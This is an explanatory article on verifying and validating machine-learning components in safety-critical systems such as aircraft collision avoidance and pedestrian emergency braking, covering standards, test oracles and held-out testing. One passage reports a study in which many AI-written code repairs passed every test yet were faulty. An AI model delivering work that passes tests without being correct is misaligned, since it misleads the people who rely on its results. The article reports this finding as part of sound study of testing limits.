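# Verification, validation and logical completeness of machine learning components in safety-critical systems

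## What are safety-critical systems, verification and validation?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and radiation therapy machines. Engineers have become very good at building them. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

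Some of these systems now contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data with machine learning instead of writing it as rules. For example, a car may use learned software to detect pedestrians in its camera images. Before such a part goes into a car or an aircraft, someone has to show that it works well enough. Engineers developed the established methods for doing this for parts that people had designed line by line.

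### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, which lets engineers compare rare reactor meltdowns with daily car crashes. Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given setting, and it varies. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline passenger does now, and an air force may accept more than an airline flying the same aircraft. Setting this level requires engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The National Academies committee warns that setting it too low can hold back innovation, just as setting it too high reduces safety.

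A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. Some risk, called residual risk, remains after every protective measure, and the developer's job is to argue, with evidence, that it is tolerable. The written argument is called an assurance case, or safety case.

Designers then divide the permitted risk among the parts of the system. In many industries, they express the safety requirement for each part as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1, while the electronic flight controls of an airliner need SIL 4. A higher level requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. For critical subsystems, engineers expect failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

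The National Academies committee compares that figure with the best result it found on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition in photographs, which was 97.0 per cent correct. The comparison is rough, because one measures wrong labels per photograph and the other measures failures of a subsystem, and one misread frame need not cause a crash. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, so a different choice of units is unlikely to close it.

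### Two questions

Verification is checking that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that the requirements and the product serve the product's actual purpose in the setting where it is used. The software engineer Barry Boehm published definitions of both terms in 1984, which teachers still pair with the questions "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

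A product can pass verification and fail validation. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) include this sample requirement: "The train doors shall open when the train is stopped." A tester can verify it by stopping the train and checking that the doors open once ground speed equals 0 mph. But the doors will also open if the train stops in a tunnel, where passengers can step out onto the track, so the product is dangerous even though it meets the requirement.

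The lecturer presents this as an ordinary requirement, which makes it a better illustration than a deliberately flawed one. Another row in the same list requires the doors to stay closed "during all operational activities", with the locks engaging at 1 mph or more. Read literally, a stop at a station is an operational activity, so the two requirements conflict, and neither test applies between 0 and 1 mph. Such mistakes are common in real projects. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* cites the software researcher Michael Jackson's explanation that different specialists write the requirements for different parts, and often nobody notices that the parts contradict each other.

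Standards bodies use the terms "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. On the same slides as the two questions, Boehm formally defines validation as evaluating finished software for "compliance with software requirements", which sounds like verification, or building the product right. In IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, validation means demonstrating that a system meets its safety requirements specification. By that definition, the train doors pass validation. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that if "requirements" means the written document, engineers have no word for a system that satisfies the document but does not meet the need.

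The car industry's ISO 26262 is closer to Boehm's questions. Gesina Schwalbe explains in the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) that validation under this standard assesses whether the requirements are sufficient for safety, usually through extensive testing of the finished product in real conditions. Machine learning researchers use "validation" to mean a simple performance test on a selected dataset, so a high validation accuracy does not amount to validation under ISO 26262.

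### The V-model

Engineers of safety-critical systems have traditionally organised this work around the V-model, a diagram in which design runs down the left side of a V and checking runs up the right. Work starts at the top left with the system's purpose and hazards. In the case of the train doors, passengers must be able to leave the train, but only onto a platform. One step down, engineers turn this into system requirements, such as when the doors may open. Next they choose an architecture, which divides the job among a speed sensor, a controller and a door motor, and then they design each part in detail. Programmers write the code at the bottom of the V.

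Each step up the right side of the V checks the design step at the same height on the left. Testers first run the controller alone against its detailed design. They then connect it to the sensor and the motor and compare the assembly with the architecture. Next, they run the complete train against the system requirements. At the top, the operator tries the train on a real line for its intended purpose. Somebody should notice the tunnel during this trial, if not before.

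A flaw in the requirements is expensive to fix at this stage because it sends everyone back to the top left of the V. Engineers therefore also try to catch errors on the way down, by checking that requirements, design and user scenarios agree before anyone builds anything. Companies that build software with machine learning do not always follow this process. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) reports that practitioners found responsibility for testing at the component, subsystem and system levels unclear. Most also said that validation in data-driven organisations means checking whether a project moved the company's key metrics, typically with an A/B test that compares two versions on live users. This approach is better suited to shopping sites than to safety-critical systems such as brakes.

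Every check on the right side of the V-model needs something to check against. A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A test oracle determines whether a test output is right, and may be a formula, a second program or a person. Both apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which a system should work. A driving system's ODD might be motorways in daytime and good weather. The V-model relies on engineers being able to write the specification before they build the part, which is harder to do for a learned component.

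### How training fixes what a network does

Most of the learned components at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers x, which may be sensor readings or the brightness values of the pixels in an image. The formula works in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and replaces any negative result with zero:

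h = max(0, Wx + b)

The result h becomes the input of the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible action. Small networks have thousands of adjustable numbers and large ones have billions.

These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, the common method for the components discussed here, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the desired output, called its label. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A training program then runs examples through the network, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the weights, which makes the network a fixed formula.

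The behaviour follows from the examples, the loss and the layout of the layers, not from an explicit rule in that formula such as "brake for children". To get different behaviour, a developer changes one of these three and trains again. Training rarely reduces the loss to zero, and the National Academies committee notes that even zero loss would not guarantee correct outputs on new images after deployment.

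### A network that replaces a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. From these it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

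The designers computed this logic in advance with a mathematical model of encounters and stored it as a lookup table, with a score for each advisory in each of 120 million situations. In flight, the system finds the nearest entry and chooses the advisory with the best score. Even after engineers reduced the table by a factor of 180, it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified avionics, which could fit a table of under 120 megabytes.

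Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. The results depended heavily on the loss function. With the usual mean squared error, the network's scores were accurate but its advice was poor. When the table called for a turn, the network's advice matched only 72 to 74 per cent of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. The researchers then put a larger penalty on errors that push the scores towards such a swap, and agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across the whole table, the network's choice differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of situations. They later split the job among 45 smaller networks to make it run faster.

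This component has an unusually good test oracle, because anyone can look up the right advice for each listed situation in the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks that researchers most often use as a reference with such a table. The networks matched it in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations where no turn is needed, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where one is. The table used in the 2026 paper has nearly 90 million entries for each previous advisory and is evidently a different version, which may explain some of the difference from the 2018 figures. Even so, a high average can hide a weakness where the advice matters, because situations that need no action fill most of the table and are easy to learn.

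Verification and validation also give different results here, but in the opposite direction to the train doors. Julian and colleagues' first network deviated from its specification but served its purpose better. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. The network probably did better because it varies smoothly where the table jumps from one entry to the next. The advantage disappeared with a revised table, the smaller networks and 10 million encounters. The probabilities were then 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, a difference too small to favour either, and the networks reversed their turning advice more often than the table did.

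The table may also contain errors. Boniol and colleagues converted it into a binary decision diagram, an exact compressed form, and checked it against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed as sensible behaviour for the system. Four of the ten fail for at least one previous advisory. Either the table or the properties are wrong in those cases, and comparing the network with the table cannot show which. The table supplies an answer for every listed situation, but we cannot assume that every answer is right.

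Their diagram also takes less than 3 megabytes per table and introduces no errors, so this job may not need a learned component. However, the diagram discards the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft approach at once. Work on the networks continues, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines hybrids that combine a network with parts of the table.

### A brake that looks for pedestrians

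No table exists for a camera. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian emergency brake for country roads that they built with industry partners and ran only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. If that falls below four seconds, a neural network draws a box around anything in the camera image that it classifies as a pedestrian. A separate check rejects images unlike those in the training data. If a detected pedestrian passes this check, the car brakes at full power.

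The main requirement is that the car should brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Any driver understands this, but a specification for the network would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. The National Academies committee makes the same point about cars in images. Borg and colleagues instead set targets for how well the network must perform. It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy and miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of five-frame sequences (half a second of video), it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

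A tester can verify such numbers on a set of labelled images. In a simulator, the program that placed the figure on the road can supply the labels. For photographs of real roads, the oracle is a person who draws the boxes by hand, and people forget boxes or put them in the wrong place. Deciding whether 93 per cent is good enough for the pedestrian is part of validation.

The risk depends partly on whether a human driver can step in. The developers identified two hazards. A missed pedestrian could easily be fatal, but they rated the situation as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost", when no pedestrian is there, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The system is at Level 1 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation maintained by the engineering society SAE, which means that the car assists and a human drives. At Level 4,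 the car drives itself within its declared domain and needs no human to intervene. This is unsupervised operation, which means operation without a human who watches and can step in. (It is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which is training without labels.) Without a driver who can brake, the developers' reason for rating a missed pedestrian as controllable no longer applies.

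## How do verification and validation change when a component is learned?

Civil aviation applies the V-model more strictly than almost any other industry. A company seeking approval for flight software normally follows DO-178C, a guideline from the American standards body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Much of the evidence DO-178C requires concerns how the code was developed, so a company can produce a surprising amount of it even for a neural network that performs poorly.

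### How conventional flight software earns approval

The work starts with a safety analysis of what could happen if the software fails. This analysis sets a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. Level C is for "major" failures, which noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload.

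Suppose the train doors described earlier had to meet these rules, and someone had corrected the requirement so that the doors open only when the train is stopped and at a platform. The code might contain this line:

if stopped and at_platform then open_doors

The developers record a trace from this line to the requirement, and from the requirement to the hazard of a passenger stepping onto the track. Following the traces in both directions shows them which required functions are missing and which code no requirement calls for. They must justify or remove that code. A reviewer then reads the line and judges whether it meets the requirement.

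Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised (structural coverage). At Level C, every statement must run at least once. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the door line: stopped at a platform (open), moving past a platform (closed), and stopped somewhere else, as in the tunnel (closed). If the tests leave some code unexecuted, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

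The NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the standard definition of the correctness that verification is meant to establish. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the requirements. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. The definition only helps if someone can write φ. Goodloe calls requirements that engineers can refine into φ an "actionable specification".

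### What remains of this evidence for a network

The code for a network is short, because a few loops can compute max(0, Wx + b) for every layer. Image networks need some more operations, but these are just as generic. Much the same code could advise an aircraft to turn left or draw a box around a pedestrian, because the difference is in the weights, which the program reads as data.

Some requirements of a learned component cannot be traced to specific parts of its implementation. The loops in a neural network's code can be traced to a requirement to multiply matrices, but a requirement to detect pedestrians within 80 metres cannot be traced to particular weights. Training adjusts all the weights together, so each requirement is spread across the whole network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard, lists this loss of traceability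 among the main gaps in current certification. Tracing from weights back to requirements fails too, so if a network has learned to ignore people in dark clothing, developers cannot find the weights responsible by looking for ones without a requirement.

Code review also reveals little about how a learned component will behave. A reviewer can check the loops that run the ACAS Xu network in an afternoon, but the network contains about 600,000 weights (2.4 megabytes at four bytes each), and no one could tell from reading them when the aircraft will turn.

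Structural coverage becomes very easy to achieve. Every input passes through the same loops, so one test executes every line and meets the Level C criterion. The stricter criteria add little. The main decision in the code is whether a sum is negative. With hundreds of neurons (the units that compute these sums), a single input, such as a picture of an empty road, will usually produce both outcomes and could come close to full MC/DC.

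Researchers have proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code, so that tests must activate each neuron at least once. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. A network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

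Neural network code easily complies with the conservative programming rules for critical software, such as the bans on recursion and on allocating memory during operation. The traces, reviews and coverage figures for the code would look much the same if the weights were random numbers. Only evidence about what the network does could distinguish the trained version from the random one, so verification relies heavily on testing.

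Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) conclude in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that a specification, which used to cover only the code, must now also cover the data and the learning process. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly warns that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

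### Goodloe's diagnosis

Goodloe attributes the difficulty more to the missing specification φ than to networks being "black boxes", which people often blame. A developer may have gigabytes of bird photographs, but it is unclear what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Without a specification, a tester cannot show that the system performs its intended function, or that it does nothing unintended.

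The same gap affects methods other than testing. A monitor can check in flight whether a learned autopilot stays inside a permitted area, because engineers can define the area exactly. It cannot check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Mathematical proof needs a property to prove, and Goodloe thinks the shortage of properties explains why so many researchers work on the same one, local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an input x₀ if small changes to that input do not change its answer:

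for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here δ is the size of the permitted change. Software can check this formula, at least for small networks. But a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, and keeps doing so when a few pixels change, also satisfies the formula.

Goodloe advises using learned components where an actionable specification exists. ACAS Xu is the main example, since engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means and can derive test oracles from that knowledge. For perception, Goodloe's best hope is topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics used to find stable geometric features in large datasets, which developers could then require the network to respect. This was basic research when Goodloe wrote, and it is hard to see how a geometric feature of a dataset would settle whether a particular shape in the dark is a person.

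The diagnosis distinguishes the two running examples well, but an actionable specification can still be wrong. For example, the ACAS Xu table conflicts with some of the properties proposed for it. The advice is also hard to put into practice. Without machine learning, engineers have the least success at perception, and carmakers already sell brakes that rely on cameras.

### Two Vs in a row

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned components in aviation. It treats the learned part as a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. Development of the constituent follows a W-shaped process, made of two V-models joined together, while existing standards continue to apply to everything outside it. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*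 (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, explains how the two halves of the W fit together.

The first V produces a trained model. On the way down, engineers set requirements for the model and its data, collect the data, and train the model. On the way up, they test whether the model performs well enough, generalizes to inputs it has not seen, and stays stable when inputs vary slightly. They do all this on ordinary computers in a training framework such as PyTorch or Keras.

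In the second V, engineers turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's own processor. A training framework is poorly suited to a small certified computer, and it changes too often for anyone to certify each version. Engineers therefore write or generate new code and check that it reproduces the model.

The Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD) links the Vs. It records every operation in the network, how data flows from one to the next, and the final weights. It leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. The MLMD gives programmers a complete statement of what their code must do, which they lacked in the first V. In Goodloe's terms, "compute this function" is an actionable specification, unlike "find the pedestrians", so conventional verification works again from this point on.

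Writing the description without ambiguity takes more care than the formula max(0, Wx + b) suggests. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail:

- **Level 0** is ordinary mathematics with exact numbers.
- **Level 1** adds the number format and what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so the description has to define 127 + 1.
- **Level 2** fixes the order of operations, because computers round after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0.
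- **Level 3** specifies the hardware and compiler behaviour as well, so that the deployed code matches the trained model bit for bit.

The study used ONNX as its description. ONNX is a widely supported file format for exchanging models and the most obvious candidate for an unambiguous description, but it is still somewhat ambiguous. It mostly reaches level 0, although some of its definitions lack important details, and it falls short of level 1 because it does not define what happens when a number is out of range. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related uses.

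### Does the deployed code behave like the model?

A company could require the deployed code to match the trained model bit for bit, but it would then have to reproduce every quirk of the training framework. It could also repeat all the tests from the first V on the flight hardware. To reduce this work, Valot and colleagues propose calculating how far the deployed code can deviate from the trained model without invalidating any test result from the first V.

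Their check on bias shows the idea. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the deployed code's answer. The bias of the trained model is its average error over n test samples, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out:

Bias₁ = (1/n) Σ (f₁(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

The designer sets a limit R on the size of the bias. Now suppose the deployed code never differs from the trained model by more than ε on these samples. Its bias is Bias₁ plus the average of the differences f₂(xᵢ) − f₁(xᵢ), and that average cannot be larger than ε. Therefore:

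|Bias₂| ≤ |Bias₁| + ε

The deployed code stays within the limit if ε is at most R − |Bias₁|. The researchers derive similar margins for other performance measures and apply the smallest.

One study applied eight checks to a network that estimates an aircraft's weight from 20 inputs, using 4,288 test samples. R² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the network's estimates account for.

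| Check | Trained model | Limit | Permitted deviation (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Bias | −0.017 | at most 0.03 in size | 0.012 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² allows the least deviation, so the deployed code had to stay within 0.008 of the trained model. On an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, the largest deviation was 0.0000007, more than ten thousand times smaller than that limit. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed, with a deviation of 0.003, and so did 16-bit and 14-bit integers. The 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed, as did bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits.

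On a second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, the margin was 0.015 and 14-bit integers failed too. (The published deviation for that case is 0.01, which would pass, but that figure was probably rounded.) A number format that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for another, so engineers have to repeat the check for each model.

Unlike most tests of learned components, this comparison needs no labels, such as boxes drawn around pedestrians, because the trained model supplies the expected outputs. Engineers can therefore run as many inputs as they can generate.

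The largest deviation on 4,288 samples may be smaller than the largest deviation over all possible inputs. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the bound to future work, and suggest that it may need specially chosen inputs instead of the ordinary test set. Their definition also preserves only overall performance, so individual answers can change. This matters for ACAS Xu because its top scores are often nearly tied.

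For networks that choose between options, the researchers shift the scores by various amounts, recount the correct choices each time, and find the largest shift that keeps accuracy above the limit. For networks that draw boxes, they move the corners of each box in the worst direction and find the largest shift in the same way. A deployed network can pass such a check and still recommend a left turn in an encounter where the trained network recommended a right turn.

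The translation can introduce mistakes. The researchers always had to adjust the exported ONNX files before a code generator would accept them. None of the generators they considered supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a design tool for critical software. Errors in this step are of a familiar kind that ordinary review and testing can find.

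### Four questions

For a learned component, "Am I building the right product?" and "Am I building the product right?" become four questions, which need different evidence.

| Question | Type | Collision-avoidance network | Pedestrian brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the requirements right? | Validation | Does the lookup table give good advice in real encounters? | Is it acceptable to miss 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres? |
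| Do the data express the requirements? | Partly each | Do the examples represent the whole table, including the turns? | Do the images show the people, roads and weather the car will meet, with correct labels? |
| Does the trained model meet the requirements? | Verification | How often does the network choose the table's advisory? | Does it reach 93 per cent accuracy on images held back from training? |
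| Does the deployed code match the model? | Verification | Does the avionics computer give the same advisory as the trained network? | Does the car's processor draw the same boxes? |

The question about data has no real counterpart in conventional software. Engineers can verify a dataset by checking it against written requirements, such as a minimum number of night-time images or a maximum rate of wrong labels, but they also have to validate that those requirements reflect the roads where the car will drive. The National Academies committee describes ML components as "specified by their training data" and lists better tools for stating data requirements as a research gap. EASA also wants developers to show that their data cover the operating conditions, which is difficult.

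A mistake here can pass every later check. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the test images may not either, because developers usually take both from the same collection. The trained model can then reach its 93 per cent without being tested on one, and the deployed code can match the model perfectly without revealing the omission. ACAS Xu largely avoids this problem because its designers can generate training examples from any part of the table.

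The table above leaves out behaviour that nobody required. Tambon and colleagues describe the US Federal Aviation Administration's Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C that covers such behaviour. The developer must show intent (the defined behaviour is what people want), correctness (the implementation has that behaviour under foreseeable conditions) and acceptability (any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety). Intent is close to validation and correctness to verification. Acceptability replaces the search for code without a requirement, but a network has no separate parts that a developer could label as unrequired. Tambon and colleagues add that the properties are hard to enforce because they lack a clear checklist, and that the approach had not been widely adopted by 2021.

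### Ladkin's objection

The second V depends on a clean boundary between what the network has learned and the ordinary software that runs it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, similarly divides an AI component into a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is comparable to a software library, so developers can often handle it with the existing methods of IEC 61508. The report offers guidance, not requirements, but courts may still treat it as a statement of good professional practice.

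Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that the scheme in TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. In such a system, a model of the aircraft and its surroundings passes information to a controller, which commands the actuators. The controller would have to be the scheme's "algorithm", which, according to TR 5469, "does not play a functional safety role". But the controller contains the neural network and all the system's knowledge of its task, and it can cause an accident directly by giving a wrong command.

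How serious this is depends on whether the network still learns during operation. If the weights are frozen, engineers could treat the whole controller network as the model and the code that multiplies its matrices as the algorithm. The report's description then fits fairly well, and so does the W-shaped process. But the F-15 network continued to adapt in flight, so the procedure that changed its weights was part of the system in operation and clearly mattered for safety. There was also no fixed model for the deployed code to match. ARP6983/ED-324 avoids the problem by excluding components that learn during operation.

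Ladkin also proposes a distinction similar to Goodloe's, between precise and vague domains. A domain is precise if questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. Networks usually serve vague domains, such as deciding whether a medical scan looks normal. They may still be accurate in these domains, but developers have to establish this through experience and expert judgement.

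### The standards in late 2026

The aviation standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development and describes it as the first international standard of its kind. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases.

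Its first edition will cover only supervised learning with frozen weights, up to Level C. Developers cannot use it where the safety analysis calls for Level A or B, as it does for an airliner's primary flight controls. The committee plans to add further techniques, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), in a second edition.

Outside aviation, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 is meant to guide the verification and validation of AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation, as a complement to testing. Voting on its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October.

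EASA is writing binding rules in stages. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

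Guidance is less developed for systems that operate with little or no human intervention, which EASA calls Level 3. EASA first addressed them in June 2026, in a non-binding draft concept paper. Developers of these systems will need a broader assurance case than the checks described here can provide.

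## Why does testing end up carrying the proof of correctness?

Testing carries most of the burden for a learned component because the alternatives run out. The reasoning goes like this:

1. To show that a component is correct, a developer has to compare what it does with what it should do.
2. Much of what a learned component should do appears only in its training examples, and nobody has written it down as requirements.
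3. Reviewers cannot read the component's behaviour from its weights.
4. A proof needs a precisely stated property, and for tasks such as finding pedestrians nobody can state the property that matters most.
5. A test needs only an input and some way to judge the output.

Every doubt that requirements, review and proof leave open therefore passes to the test stage.

Requirements often stay unwritten because they are scattered across many sources. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated expectations. It proposes using large AI models to draft formal requirements from these sources, then vetting the drafts with consistency checks and human review. The proof of correctness would then depend less on testing, but the proposal is still a research agenda.

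Proof faces a different obstacle because formal methods traditionally assume that engineers can tell what a system does from how they designed it, as Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. A learning system's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ordinary tests can still check a few things, such as whether the code computes max(0, x) correctly or whether a sum exceeds the range of its number format. To verify the intended function, developers mostly fall back on what the white paper calls "massive testing".

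The argument applies better to the pedestrian brake than to ACAS Xu, which has its table and a set of proposed properties. It also explains only why testing is used to prove correctness, and gives no reason to think testing can prove it. The National Academies committee lists testing methods among the things safety-critical machine learning still lacks.

Someone also has to turn the unwritten requirements into tests. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in a companion page with the same title as Khlaaf and Ryan's, call this requirement encoding and say it takes knowledge of both the application and the learning technology. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, observe that tests are often the only "executable specification" designers have. When that is the case, any requirement without a test is missing from the specification.

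### What a passed test shows

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* restates this in terms of bounds. If testers find 12 inputs on which a network fails, they know that it fails on at least 12, but to call it safe they would need to know that it fails on at most some acceptable number.

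Testing every input would solve this, and for ACAS Xu it is nearly possible. Julian and colleagues compared their network with every entry in the table, although a real encounter can fall between two entries. Testing every input is impossible in practice for a camera, because even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. Most of them look like static, and nobody can list the others.

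Ordinary software can pass every test and still be incorrect. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests for each repair. A stricter audit overturned 26.8 per cent of the repairs that had passed every test, and it only searched for inputs that would expose a fault, so it could have missed some. When the AI agents instead worked from a formal specification and a proof tool checked the result, almost every repair that passed the tests also passed the proof check. This method can't be applied to a pedestrian detector in the same way, because the detector has no such specification.

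Testing can show somewhat more than Dijkstra's remark suggests if testers draw their tests at random from the conditions of use. If every test passes, they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, though establishing a very low limit takes an enormous number of tests.

### Held-out test sets

The basic test of a learned component uses examples that the developers kept out of training. The University of York asks that test data be separate from the learning data and cover enough of the operating conditions. Developers usually set aside two collections, one for choosing settings and one for the final measurement (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, *Machine Learning Testing*, 2019).

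Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled road images, each with one pedestrian. The developer might train a network on 8,000, compare designs on 1,000 and keep the last 1,000 for a final test. If the network detects the pedestrian in 930 of those, it scores 93 per cent.

Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near copies of the same scene in both the training and test sets, and the test score then partly measures memorization. Splitting the data by journey instead of by frame avoids this.

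The average can also mislead. If 50 of the final 1,000 images show night scenes and the network misses the pedestrian in 40 of them, it can find 97 per cent of pedestrians by day and only 20 per cent at night, yet still score 93 per cent overall. For this reason, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) includes separate results for each slice of the data among its layers of testing, but developers can only check slices they have thought of.

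### Testing without a right answer

Every test described so far needs a label, and labels may be expensive or unavailable. Researchers call this the oracle problem. SEBoK's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* cites a survey in which engineers named it among the main difficulties of machine learning. Zhang and colleagues repeat an old observation that nobody would need to write such programs if the right answers were already known.

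That is too strong for the pedestrian brake, because most people can see at a glance whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. The main problem there is the cost of having people label millions of photographs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes DeepGini, a tool that reduces this effort by selecting for labelling the images on which the network's scores for several categories are nearly equal. DeepGini would probably not select an image in which the network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post.

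Marijan and Gotlieb also attribute the missing oracle to learned systems giving different outputs for the same input. This applies to systems that keep learning or choose outputs at random. A network with frozen weights gives the same output each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, but the tester still doesn't know whether that output is right.

Metamorphic testing gets around the missing label by checking a relation between two outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. Let f be the network, T the change to the input and T′ the change that should follow in the output. The test is whether

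f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

If a network draws a box around a pedestrian from pixel 100 to pixel 140 in an image 640 pixels wide, the box should run from 500 to 540 when the tester mirrors the image. If the box vanishes, the network got at least one of the two images wrong, and the tester can detect this without labeling either image. The same check works on ACAS Xu without consulting the table. Mirroring an encounter, including the previous advisory, should change a left-turn advisory to a right-turn advisory, unless the designers built in a preference for one side.

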